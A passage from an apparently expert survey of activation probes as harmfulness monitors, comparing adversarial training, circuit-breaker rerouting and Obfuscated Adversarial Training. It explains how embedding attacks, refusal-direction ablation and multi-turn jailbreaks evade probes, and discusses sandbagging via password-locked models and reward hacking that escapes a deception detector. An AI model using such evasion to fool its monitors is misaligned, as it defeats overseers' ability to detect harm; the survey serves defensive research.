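| After ablating the LAT model's direction | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

The team had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, but it concentrated the differences in two. They conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable than the other versions to ablation of its own refusal direction. For the comparison with the standard model, the evidence is a rate of 16.9% against 20.4%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

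The comparison also varies both the model and the direction, because each model is tested against its own direction. When all three are tested against the same direction, the LAT model keeps the most refusals in both rows that allow the comparison. The 38.1% refusal rate for the model with embedding perturbations is similarly misleading. Its own direction removes few refusals, but the LAT model's direction cuts its refusal rate to 13.7%, so its refusals were not especially robust. Against the most damaging direction tested on each model, the refusal rate is 16.9% for the LAT model, 13.7% for the model with embedding perturbations and 10.8% for the third model. This suggests that LAT made refusal somewhat more robust and also produced a direction that captures refusal better in all three models.

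It is less clear that LAT made harmful requests easier to detect. The largest change was in the second component, but a component can have a large share of the total without helping a probe. In the example with (4, 3) and (4, −3), the second component accounts for 36% of the total, but the differences along it cancel out, so it does not help identify the harmful request. The team also plotted activations from four layers in two dimensions, and harmful and harmless requests looked less separate after LAT than before. They did not measure a probe's recall. Layer 14 remained the most effective place to ablate the direction in all three models, so LAT had apparently not moved the refusal signal to a different depth, which is useful to know when designing a monitor.

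### Why a concentrated signal is easy to read and to remove

When a signal lies mostly along one direction, a probe can read it with a single set of weights, but an attacker with access to the activations can also delete it with a single subtraction. In the examples above, ablating (1, 0) leaves differences of length 1 where the pairs agreed closely and of length 3 where they did not.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studies where this concentration comes from, using a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. It measures concentration by stable rank, the total squared length divided by the part along the strongest component. A lower stable rank means a more concentrated signal. The two examples have stable ranks of 34/32 = 1.06 and 50/32 = 1.56.

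Labunets's explanation is that training a model to begin with a given token pushes its last-layer activation toward the vector for that token. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I'm sorry", training pushes the activations for all harmful requests in much the same direction. He proves that the stable rank of the training targets is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common opening token. The stable rank is therefore 1.25 if 80% of refusals open with the same token, and 4 if four openings are equally common. In his experiments, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks in the activations and with refusals that were harder to ablate.

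He did not study LAT, so repeated openings may be unrelated to the concentration that Abbas and colleagues found. But his result suggests a tradeoff for developers. Varied refusals should protect an open-weight model somewhat better against ablation, but a probe might need several directions to read them. Customers of a hosted model cannot ablate anything, so a concentrated signal is mostly an advantage there.

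The advantage depends on what the signal represents. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. Harmfulness appears at the last token of the instruction, and refusal appears at the tokens that follow it. A probe for refusal is a poor monitor because its score will tend to be low whenever a jailbreak succeeds. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what their direction represents. They computed it from plain requests, so it may track harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two.

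### Harmless requests that drift toward harmful ones

Training can also make a monitor worse by moving harmless activations closer to harmful ones. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) examines requests that only look harmful. Before adversarial training with refusal features, their activations clustered with those of harmless requests. Afterwards they lay between the harmless and harmful clusters, and the paper attributes the increase in over-refusal to this shift. Because of the same shift, a probe on the new model would need a higher threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, and would then miss more harmful requests.

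*X-Boundary* (2025) reports a similar problem with training that pushes harmful activations away without setting a clear boundary between them and safe ones. Safe requests near the boundary end up among the harmful ones. The paper adds a loss term that explicitly separates the two groups. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave the same protection as circuit breakers against one multi-turn attack, with an average over-refusal rate 20.05% lower. This separation might also help a probe, though the paper focuses on refusals.

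### Monitors trained on the defended models

In the most direct test, Bailey and colleagues trained new monitors on the activations of versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers and with LAT. The monitors included linear probes and small neural network probes. Some monitors scored only the last token of the prompt, and others scored every token of the answer.

Embedding attacks that broke these models often lowered the monitors' scores too, although the attacks did not target the monitors. Against circuit breakers, the attacks succeeded 95% of the time. Bailey and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers contain an implicit detector of harmfulness, since the model has to detect harmful activations before it can scramble them. An input that gets past this internal detector may get past an external one for the same reason.

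If so, rerouting and a probe are not independent layers of defence. Suppose rerouting stops 90% of attacks and a probe detects 90% of all attacks. If their failures were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. If the probe misses exactly the attacks that get past rerouting, 10% get past both, the same as with rerouting alone.

Monitors that scored the whole answer held up better. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, they lost little recall on the circuit-breaker model. But their scores for attacks moved much closer to those for benign text, so a commercial system that allows only 0.1% false positives would need a higher threshold and might miss many of these attacks.

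One monitor did much better on the circuit-breaker model than on the original. It was an out-of-distribution detector, which learns only what ordinary use looks like and flags anything unusual. Bailey and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the activations on benign prompts, with mean μ and covariance Σ, which records how widely the activations vary in each direction. The detector's score rises with the distance

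d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

This distance measures a deviation relative to how much benign activations vary in that direction. If benign activations are centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 5 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, then the activation (5, 0) is at distance 5/5 = 1, which is unremarkable. The activation (0, 5) has the same length but is at distance 5/0.5 = 10.

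Bailey and colleagues think the detector improved because rerouting makes harmful activations more unusual. That explanation fits the training objective. Zou and colleagues also reported that many rerouted activations have larger norms, which would raise the distance further.

However, this explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea of an implicit detector. If an attack succeeds because the model doesn't recognise its activations as harmful, rerouting should not change them, and they should look no more unusual than before. The attack may trigger rerouting at the end of the prompt, where this detector reads, but too weakly to prevent a harmful answer. Or breaking a hardened model may require a more unusual input. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would make the improvement a dependable effect of rerouting. In any case, attacks aimed at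 both the model and the monitors defeated every monitor, including this detector, and still obtained harmful answers more than 75% of the time.

### The same answer in a longer conversation

Text attacks that need no access to the model's internals can have a similar effect. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes small neural-network probes trained on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on the rerouted version, with the circuit breaker set as harmful text and the retain set as benign text. The probes classified 99.7% of tokens correctly on the original model and 99.9% on the rerouted one. In a two-dimensional plot, harmful and benign text overlapped heavily on the original model and separated clearly on the rerouted one.

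These figures probably make rerouting look better for monitoring than it is. The rerouted model was trained on the same two datasets, so it had already learned to separate them. The team also seems to have split the data by token, which would put tokens from the same answer in both the training and test sets. And the plots compare the original model's last layer with the rerouted model's layer 20, where the rerouting loss applies.

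The probes did much worse on successful attacks. Automated multi-turn attacks, which approach a harmful request gradually over up to ten turns, succeeded in 54.2% of trials against the rerouted model. The team then studied five conversations that it had conducted and checked by hand. It kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. As more turns were included, the probes generally classed fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop between one turn and two. With the whole conversation included, the answer's activations in both models were closer to those of the benign text than to those of the harmful text. When a direct harmful request replaced the conversation, the activations on the same answer moved back toward those of the harmful text.

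Pasting the earlier conversation into a single user message gave nearly the same result, so the content of the earlier text matters, not its division into turns. Five conversations are too few to estimate a probe's recall. The probes' training data also contained only single-turn examples, and adding long conversations might have helped. The study still suggests why Bullwinkel and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found circuit breakers weak in long conversations. The context may prevent both the rerouting and the probe from distinguishing the harmful answer from a benign one.

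### A capability behind a gate

The clearest evidence that rerouting does not destroy a model's ability to give harmful answers comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. A weak monitor would matter less if that ability were gone. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied password-locked models, which answer multiple-choice questions correctly only if the prompt contains a password. They found a direction that separates locked from unlocked activations. Setting the coordinate along it to its unlocked value recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Setting the coordinate to zero, which ablates the direction, worked on some models and failed on others.

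They then applied rerouting on top of the password lock in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The same intervention that had recovered 99% of the lost accuracy on the plain lock now recovered −11%, meaning it made the model slightly worse. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. With the password, the model's accuracy was still within 0.04 of the base model's ceiling, and removing the rerouting adapter restored the plain password lock. The team describes the capability as gated rather than destroyed.

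The result from removing the adapter is to be expected, because removing a LoRA adapter restores the original weights. The accuracy with the password is better evidence, because it shows the capability working while the rerouting is in place. But the rerouting had targeted the activations that occur without the password, so the experiment shows that rerouting can block one way of reaching a capability while leaving another open, though this may not be true of every rerouted model. Che and colleagues found similar evidence for harmful content when fine-tuning restored most of a rerouted model's biology knowledge.

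In one failed attempt to undo the rerouting, the team fitted a linear map that returned the activations almost exactly to their unlocked position along the separating direction, with an error of 0.01, but the model remained locked. A probe reading that direction at that point would have scored the model as unlocked, even though it still answered like a locked one. The team attributes the failure to rerouting acting again in later layers each time the model runs, which undoes any fixed change made earlier.

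Multiple-choice scores can hide this difference. On a rerouted model released by other researchers, the intervention appeared to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when the team compared only the scores of the possible answers. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the actual recovery was 35%. A test of a monitor can be misleading in the same way if it counts a harmful answer as successful without checking that the text makes sense.

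The separating direction also detected sandbagging on plain locks. When the team fitted it on school science questions, it identified sandbagging on questions about hazardous knowledge with an AUROC of about 1.0. When they fitted it on one way of inducing sandbagging, such as a prompt, and tested it on another, such as fine-tuning, the average AUROC fell to 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, and individual runs ranged from 0 to 1. A direction that tracks how a model was made to withhold answers may therefore be useless once a developer changes the method.

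### What a monitor's designer may assume

A probe will probably still separate plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones, because most of that separation exists before safety training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 on three base models with no safety training and 0.946 to 0.976 on the chat models built from them. A frozen probe also kept an AUROC of 0.892 to 0.997 on Llama models after fine-tuning had damaged their refusals. That fine-tuning was neither LAT nor rerouting, and a probe trained before rerouting could do considerably worse afterward.

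A probe's old threshold may stop working even when its AUROC stays high. Suppose benign scores average 0 and harmful scores average 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives and a recall of 99.6%. If training lowers every score by 3, recall falls to 37%. If training raises every score by 3, the probe flags 75% of benign requests. The AUROC is unchanged in both cases. In the fine-tuned Llama models, the threshold was less accurate the further the scores had moved, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

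A developer can easily reset the threshold on benign traffic, which is plentiful, but this only controls false alarms. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, accuracy after such a reset ranged from 0.45 to 0.97 on 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, where flagging every prompt would have scored 0.67. The developer therefore also needs harmful examples from the new model, including successful attacks and long conversations, and should measure the probe's recall on those separately.

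An out-of-distribution detector is worth trying on a rerouted model alongside a refitted probe. But a designer should not multiply the failure rates of rerouting and a monitor as if they were independent, or relax the monitor assuming the harmful capability is gone. Without training aimed at the probe itself, any gain in detectability is a side effect that the next round of training could remove.

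## Training a model to keep a frozen probe accurate

LAT and rerouting may or may not keep a probe accurate, because neither training objective includes one. Obfuscated Adversarial Training (OAT) includes a probe in its objective, and it trains the language model while leaving the probe unchanged. Bailey and colleagues proposed OAT after finding that retraining the monitor alone did not work. After more than 70 rounds, they could still use their attack to find activations that the monitor missed.

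### The training loop

Bailey and colleagues first trained a linear probe for 1,024 steps to tell harmful exchanges from benign ones. The harmful text came from the circuit breaker dataset, and the benign text from UltraChat and XSTest. They then froze the probe and trained only a LoRA adapter on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for 2,048 steps with batches of 16.

At each training step, an adversary adds a few freely adjustable embedding vectors to every harmful request in the batch. Over 32 gradient steps, it searches for vectors that make the model give the harmful answer while the probe scores the exchange as harmless. One update to the adapter then changes the model so that the probe scores those exchanges as harmful. For the next batch, the adversary repeats the search with fresh vectors against the slightly changed model.

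Freezing the probe's weights w means training can lower the loss only by changing the model's activations. Otherwise, it could retrain the monitor instead. The drawback is that training also fits the model to any flaw in the probe. If the probe learned to react to alarming vocabulary during its original 1,024 steps, OAT trains the model to keep that reaction reliable.

Bailey and colleagues say the method would also work with nonlinear probes, out-of-distribution detectors and monitors built on sparse autoencoders, but they tested it only with a linear probe for harmfulness.

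### The loss terms

Let D be the probe's score, between 0 and 1. The adversary minimises

L_attack = −log P(harmful answer) + D

so it gains both from making the harmful answer more likely and from lowering the probe's score. The model then trains on

L_model = −log D(h_adv) − log(1 − D(h_benign)) + λ L_KL

where h_adv stands for the activations on exchanges that the adversary has altered and h_benign for those on ordinary exchanges. Suppose that the adversary has pushed the score of a harmful exchange down to 0.03, while a benign exchange scores 0.02. The first term is then 3.51 and the second 0.02. If training raises the harmful score to 0.6 and leaves the benign one alone, the two terms add up to 0.53. If it reaches 0.6 by pushing every activation the same way, so that the benign exchange also scores 0.6, they add up to 1.43. The second term therefore keeps the model from satisfying the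 probe by making everything look harmful.

Neither of these terms depends on what the model writes, so a model could satisfy both while becoming useless at ordinary tasks. The objective includes L_KL to prevent this. Bailey and colleagues compute L_KL on clean inputs in their backdoor experiments, and OAT presumably does the same. L_KL helps preserve the model's answers to benign requests, while the benign probe term helps keep the probe accurate on them.

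A short calculation shows what the probe terms ask of the model. For a linear probe, D = σ(w · h + b), and the gradient of −log D with respect to the activation is

−(1 − D) w

Lowering the loss therefore moves h along w with a strength of 1 − D, which is 0.97 at a score of 0.03 and 0.4 at a score of 0.6. On benign text, it moves h in the opposite direction with strength D. At the layer the probe reads, the loss depends only on the component of h along w. The rest of the activation, including whatever part produces the harmful answer, does not affect it.

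### How OAT differs from targeted LAT

Bailey and colleagues cite targeted LAT as their inspiration. Both methods use an adversary that pushes the model toward a specific harmful answer, but they have quite different training targets.

| | Targeted LAT | OAT |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary changes | Activations on the request, at several layers | Extra embedding vectors added to the request |
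| What the adversary wants | A harmful answer instead of a refusal | A harmful answer with a low probe score |
| What the model trains to do under attack | Refuse | Keep the probe score high |
| What protects ordinary use | A loss on benign conversations | A probe term on benign text and a KL term |
| What the developer must run afterwards | Only the model | The model and the same probe |

OAT's objective has no term for refusal. A model that complied with every harmful request would score perfectly on both probe terms as long as the probe flagged every one of those answers. A developer could combine OAT's terms with those of targeted LAT, but Bailey and colleagues tested OAT on its own.

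The methods also limit the adversary differently. LAT sets an explicit norm bound, but the description of OAT gives none, so the number of steps is the practical limit. OAT's adversary uses Adam, an optimiser that typically changes each number by about the learning rate, here 0.001, at each step. In 32 steps, each of a vector's 4,096 numbers can move by only about 0.03, and the whole vector by a distance of about 2. OAT therefore trains the model against a fairly local search around the vectors' starting points.

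### Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Every 128 training steps, Bailey and colleagues ran a new attack on the model and measured the probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate. Recall rose during training. This is encouraging, but a defence that does well against the attack used to develop it can still do poorly against a longer one, so they also attacked the finished model with a much larger budget.

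| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Without OAT | With OAT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps used by the attack | 256 | 16,384 |
| Approximate time on one GPU | 10 minutes | 10 hours |
| Attack success rate | 95% | 35% |
| Probe recall at 1% false positives | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the February 2025 version of the paper and are for a model released in 2024. Bailey and colleagues published a later version at a 2026 conference, and its abstract does not mention OAT.

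The attacker's search needed 64 times as many steps (16,384 instead of 256) and took about 60 times as long, so each step still took a little over two seconds. The probe detected none of the resulting attacks. The share of attacks that were both harmful and unflagged fell from 95% to 35%, entirely because fewer attacks succeeded.

OAT lowered the success rate even though it has no refusal term. The most likely explanation is that the attacker has to both evade the probe and get a harmful answer, and OAT has made the probe harder to evade, so more of the search goes toward the probe and less toward the answer. If so, 35% is only the rate this search had reached when it stopped. Bailey and colleagues expect that a longer search, or one that gives more weight to the harmful answer, would succeed more often.

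The factor of 64 is also a rough measure. It compares 95% success on one model with 35% on the other, so it understates how much work an attacker would need to reach 95% against OAT. But an attacker who only needs the monitor to miss half of the harmful answers, rather than all of them, might have stopped well before 16,384 steps. A curve showing success and recall at every budget would be much more informative than two endpoints.

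### Why a higher price is not robustness

OAT delays the attacker's success, whereas a robust defence would keep the success rate low however long the search ran. Adding six bits to a cryptographic key makes searching for it take 64 times as much computation, and designers normally choose keys long enough to make a search hopeless. Almost any serious attacker can run a search for ten hours on one GPU.

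The attacker may also need to run the search only once, because the attack in this test finds a single addition that works across many requests, including ones not used in the search. The defence would be a much greater obstacle if the attacker needed ten hours for each request rather than ten hours in total.

The result looks worse for the defender when the two sides' step counts are compared. During training, the adversary took 32 steps per batch over 2,048 batches, or 65,536 in all. The attack that defeated the finished model took 16,384, a quarter as many. The steps are not strictly comparable, since the training adversary searched separately for each example while the model kept changing. But no single search during training ran for more than 32 steps, and the final attack ran 512 times as long. Training against a stronger adversary is therefore an obvious next step. Bailey and colleagues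 call for research into how the outcome changes as both sides use more compute. OAT could become practical for large developers if doubling the defender's compute more than doubled the compute an attacker needs. If the attacker's requirement grew more slowly than the defender's, OAT would still only delay attacks.

An attacker who can set embeddings can also leave the monitor off, so OAT would be useful mainly behind an interface that accepts only text. There, each attempt passes through the provider's systems, and an attacker who needed 64 times as many attempts would leave far more flagged requests for the provider to notice. However, Bailey and colleagues did not test OAT against text attacks, and it may not increase the number of text attempts needed by as much as it increases the number of gradient steps on embeddings.

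### A direction that accompanies harm without causing it

Whether a better version of OAT could be robust depends on whether the model needs the part of the activation along the probe's direction, w, to write a harmful answer. A good fit to labelled examples shows that activations on harmful text usually lie far along w, but it doesn't show that they have to. If they don't, the model could still write harmful text that the probe misses.

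Bailey and colleagues describe a case favourable to a defender, in which only activations along one "harmfulness direction" can produce harmful behaviour. An attacker could not then obtain the behaviour and also fool a linear probe that reads that direction. Their results rule this out for the original model, where the attack succeeded 95% of the time at zero recall. OAT would have to create the dependence on that direction.

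A simplified example shows why the loss might not do so. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer whenever an internal quantity, a, exceeds 1, and another quantity, r, measures how alarming the request looks. The probe reads s = k × r and raises an alarm when s exceeds 1. On a typical harmful request, a and r are both 3 and k is 1, so s is 3 and the probe catches it. An attacker who keeps a at 3 but lowers r by a little more than 2 gets the harmful answer without raising an alarm.

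Training can raise the probe's score by increasing k to 8. The same request then scores 24, eight times as much as before. The attacker now has to bring r below 1/8, which takes a reduction of 2.875 instead of 2, an increase of less than half. No value of k can push the required reduction beyond 3, because s is zero whenever r is zero. Raising k can also cause false positives. A harmless request with r = 0.2 scores 0.2 at first and 1.6 afterwards, so the probe flags it.

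The robust solution would be for the model to write a itself into the direction that the probe reads, so that s = a. Any attack that brought the score below 1 would then bring a below 1 too, and the harmful answer would disappear. Both solutions give high scores on ordinary harmful text, so training favours the robust one only if the adversary regularly lowers r to almost nothing while keeping a high. An adversary with 32 steps may not get that far, and a real network may have no single quantity like a to write. Bailey and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that models can carry out the same behaviour through many different activations.

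Their other experiments show that this flexibility has limits. In the SQL test, the model's code got worse as the attack had to fool probes at more layers. They also tried to make a model's activations perpendicular to the usual ones without changing its output, but failed. Activations on two unrelated conversations typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, and pushing the altered activations that far from the originals left the output mostly incoherent.

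That failure should give little reassurance to someone relying on one linear probe, because evading the probe takes a much smaller change. Suppose an activation of length 1 has a component of 0.3 along w. Removing that component eliminates the probe's signal, yet the remaining vector has a cosine of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, with the original. The SQL result is more useful to a defender because it suggests that a monitor reading many layers is harder to evade without hurting the model's performance. OAT could be combined with such a monitor.

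A probe's direction can also stop tracking a behaviour without any attacker. *The Obfuscation Atlas* studies reinforcement learning in a coding environment where a model can cheat by hard-coding test answers. The model's activations sometimes stop triggering a deception detector, which the paper attributes to drift during training that occurs whether or not the training penalises detection. A developer who had used OAT would therefore have to check the frozen probe after any further training, and perhaps run OAT again.

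### Inside two smaller models

In 2026, another researcher examined two Llama 3.2 models trained OAT-style, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each had one LoRA adapter and six frozen linear probes, placed at different layers to score the tokens of the model's answer. The researcher studied what the adapters had learned and what happened to it under attack.

The adapters' outputs lined up with the probes. In each layer, one attention module and one feed-forward module write to the residual stream, and the adapter on each can write in only 64 directions. The space of those directions contained roughly half of the probe direction's squared length in the 1B model, 15 to 17 times as much as a random space of the same size would, and roughly two-thirds in the 3B model, 31 to 33 times as much. The strongest single output direction had a cosine with the probe of 0.59 to 0.66 in the 1B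 model and 0.76 to 0.78 in the 3B model, while two random directions in the residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This alignment is expected from the gradient calculation, since the loss rewards movement along w.

The alignment did not make the adapters strong enough to resist an attack. The researcher measured how far an attack moved the output of these modules along the probe's direction, and how much of that movement came from each module's own adapter. A negative number means a shift toward looking harmless.

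| Attack steps | 1B, total shift | 1B, adapter's part | 3B, total shift | 3B, adapter's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.100 | +0.012 | −0.062 | +0.023 |
| 64 | −0.187 | +0.014 | −0.234 | −0.002 |
| 128 | −0.245 | +0.016 | −0.417 | −0.029 |
| 256 | −0.307 | +0.019 | −0.527 | −0.041 |

In the 1B model, the adapter pushed back toward "harmful" at every budget, but at 256 steps the total shift was 16 times as large and in the opposite direction. The adapter accounted for only 1% to 2% of the total change across all directions. In the 3B model, the adapter's contribution along the probe's direction fell by about two-thirds, from +0.062 without an attack to +0.021 at 256 steps. The adapter could still write in the right direction, but the attack had suppressed whatever normally activates it, much as lowering r defeats a large k in the simplified model.

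These figures probably understate the adapters' overall influence. Adapters elsewhere in each layer also changed the writing modules' inputs, and most of that effect passed through the original weights, so this calculation doesn't attribute it to the local adapter.

The researcher then let the models write freely and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of 500 benign examples. The table shows how many attacked answers the probes detected and the average StrongREJECT score (0 to 1).

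| Attack steps | 1B, detected | 1B, harmfulness | 3B, detected | 3B, harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.7% | 0.68 | 61.7% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.7% | 0.73 | 35.0% | 0.76 |
| 128 | 0% | 0.77 | 13.3% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0% | 0.81 | 0% | 0.81 |

At the largest budget, the probes detected 0 of 60 cases on each model. The 60 cases are 20 prompts attacked three times each, so they carry less information than 60 separate prompts would. With 20 independent prompts, zero detections would be consistent with a true recall of up to about 14%, which would still be poor for a monitor.

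At every budget, the probes flagged every answer from attacks that didn't try to evade them. Those answers had harmfulness scores of 0.80 to 0.85. Evading the probes made answers less harmful, but only slightly by 256 steps, when the average score was 0.81 with evasion and 0.85 without it. The SQL result might have led one to hope for a much larger drop. However, StrongREJECT measures how harmful an answer looks, while running code against a database is a stricter test of whether an answer works.

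The probes also flagged 95% of plain harmful requests on the 1B model and 100% on the 3B model, although the models mostly refused them. A high score evidently reflected something about the request. Together with the attack results, this shows that the score could be high when the model gave no harmful answer and low when it gave one. Flagging refused requests might be acceptable in a monitor for malicious requests, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probes read a direction the model needs to do harm.

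The last experiment tested this more directly. The researcher removed the part of the adapters' output that lay along the probes' directions and compared the effect with that of removing a random part of equal size. At 32 attack steps, the detection rate dropped by about 11 percentage points on the 1B model and 8 on the 3B model, while harmfulness scores dropped by only about 0.03. At 256 steps, harmfulness changed by −0.02 and +0.003. The removed part helped the probes detect harmful answers, but the models could write nearly the same answers without it. The test is incomplete because it removed only the adapters' contribution at six layers, leaving the rest of each activation's component along w. The result gives partial support to the view that training strengthened a signal that accompanies the harmful computation, without making the computation depend on that signal.

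These results come from one trained checkpoint per size, with no matched model trained without OAT, so it is unclear how much of the alignment comes from OAT, or whether OAT made these models harder to attack at all. The probes on both models failed completely by 256 steps, the same number at which the attack by Bailey and colleagues defeated the probe on a model without OAT. The models and attacks differ too much for this match to show whether OAT helped. The 3B model resisted the attack longer than the 1B model, but with only one checkpoint of each, the difference could be due to chance variation in training.

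### Costs that remain unmeasured

Bailey and colleagues report no capability scores or over-refusal rates for OAT, so we don't yet know whether the extra work it imposes on attackers justifies any loss of usefulness to ordinary users. The KL term should limit that loss, but Le and colleagues measured a large drop in mathematics performance after LAT on Llama-3, which also used a KL term. OAT may well do less damage because it changes the weights through a small adapter and doesn't have to teach the model new refusals, but this hasn't been tested.

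The effect on false alarms is also unknown. Recall at 1% false positives doesn't measure it, because the threshold is reset for each model. The analysis of the smaller models found no false alarms on 20 separate benign prompts, but that is too few to distinguish a 1% rate from a 10% rate.

OAT may increase false alarms on unusual but harmless inputs. When the researcher attacked benign prompts in the 1B model to lower their probe scores, the adapter pushed those activations toward "harmful" too, so it may react to disturbance in general as well as to harm. OAT's benign term includes borderline examples from XSTest, but the same dataset did not prevent over-refusal in circuit breakers. Measuring false alarms on OR-Bench and on ordinary traffic before and after OAT would test for this problem.

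## Fine-tuning against probes that are refitted as the model changes

In LAT and OAT, an adversary searches for perturbations that make the model or its monitor fail. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) uses a probe in training without an adversary. The model answers prompts normally, a probe scores the activations on those answers, and the loss pushes the scores toward the probe's benign side. OAT, by contrast, trains the model to keep the score high on harmful text.

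A model can lower this loss by writing harmless answers, which makes it safer. It can lower the loss equally without becoming safer, by changing its activations so that the probe scores its harmful answers as benign.

### The loss on the model's own answers

For an activation h, the probe's score is z = w · h + b, without the function σ, so it can be any number. A positive score means harmful. The loss averages a hinge over all the tokens of the model's answers:

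L_probe = mean of max(0, 1 + z)

Suppose an answer has three tokens with scores of 0.4, −0.3 and −1.2. Their losses are 1.4, 0.7 and 0, which average to 0.7. The probe already classes the second token as benign, but that token still adds to the loss because the loss requires a margin of 1. The third token is beyond the margin, so it has no effect on the update. Libon and colleagues also tried cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero, and got very similar results.

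The full objective adds a KL term:

L = L_probe + β L_KL

As in OAT, L_KL keeps the model close to the original, here on ordinary instruction-following answers. With β = 16, a divergence of 0.02 would add 0.32 to the loss, bringing the example's total to 1.02. L_KL covers only benign exchanges, so neither loss term specifies what the model should write in response to a harmful request.

As with OAT, moving the activations changes the answer only if the later layers depend on the part that the probe reads.

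### Frozen and refitted probes

To test whether a probe could instil harmlessness, the team started from two models that comply with harmful requests: Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) with its refusal direction removed, and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 (2023), which has no moderation mechanism. They trained the probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 benign completions from BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled answers, and gave every token the label of its completion. Fine-tuning ran for 50 steps, each of which used the model's answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts and updated only a LoRA adapter.

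In one version, the team kept the probe frozen. In a second, which they call a continuously updated probe, they trained the probe for up to 2,000 further steps after every model update, using the same 1,500 completions run through the changed model. In a third, they discarded the probe after each update and fitted a new one from scratch, and the results were often close to those of the second.

Fine-tuning against the frozen probe failed. The probe's loss fell to zero, but the average StrongREJECT score on 100 harmful prompts stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. In the first few steps, the activations on harmful and benign text shifted together along −w until the probe classified all of them as benign, although the two groups remained as separable as before.

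Refitting removes the benefit of such a shift. For example, suppose harmful answers score 1.5 and benign answers score −1.5, so a harmful token incurs a penalty of 2.5. If the model shifts every activation so that all scores fall by 3, the harmful token scores −1.5 and incurs no penalty. A refitted probe can raise b by 3, which returns the scores and the penalty to their original values. To reduce the penalty, the model must then either change what it writes or change its activations in a way that refitting does not undo. Over a full training run, the refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction, so the model evidently did more than shift every activation by a constant.

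The team also tested a set of 16 probes on nonlinear features of the activation. This detector, which they call a polytope, classifies a token as harmful if any of the probes does. At the start of fine-tuning, it separated harmful from benign activations about as well as a single linear probe, but fine-tuning against it produced a safer model in most tests.

### Harmfulness, DPO and steering

From each run, the team considered only the steps that kept at least 95% of the original utility and chose the one with the lowest harmfulness on the 100 prompts. Utility is the average of MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval relative to the starting model. They then tested the chosen step on 40 different harmful prompts. The table gives StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer. DPO trained the model on pairs of harmful and benign answers.

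| | Mistral, direct | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, prefilling | Llama, direct | Llama, GCG | Llama, prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3 with its refusals intact | – | – | – | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
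| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The GCG results are weak evidence of robustness because GCG made both starting models less harmful than direct requests did. DPO has the lowest harmfulness score under GCG on Llama, 0.03, but the same model scores 0.52 on direct requests. Prefilling is a better test, since it left the starting models about as harmful as direct requests did and raised the ordinary Llama-3's score from 0.09 to 0.59. Updated probes did far better than DPO against prefilling on both models. Neither attack was adapted to the probe training, which is why Libon and colleagues say the results cannot establish security.

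In a separate comparison on Mistral, every method used the same pairs of answers. Training against updated probes gave a better balance of safety and utility than DPO when there were few pairs, and about the same balance with 5,000 pairs. It beat two steering methods, including CAA, at every dataset size.

The utility average obscures a drop in IFEval. Training against the updated linear probe lowered IFEval from 0.45 to 0.39 on Mistral and from 0.58 to 0.51 on Llama, while GSM8K rose or stayed level. IFEval and GSM8K had only 100 questions each, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

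The trained models also withstood a tool that removes refusal directions. It changed the scores of models trained against updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07, but raised the score of the ordinary Llama-3 from 0.09 to 0.76. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the tool searches for changes that reduce refusals, and the probe-trained models hardly refuse. Further fine-tuning undid the protection much more easily. After 75 training steps on 400 harmless conversations, the score of the Llama model trained against the polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the ordinary Llama-3 rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. If a company sold fine-tuning of such a model, customers with harmless aims would probably remove the protection by accident.

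### Reinterpreting the request

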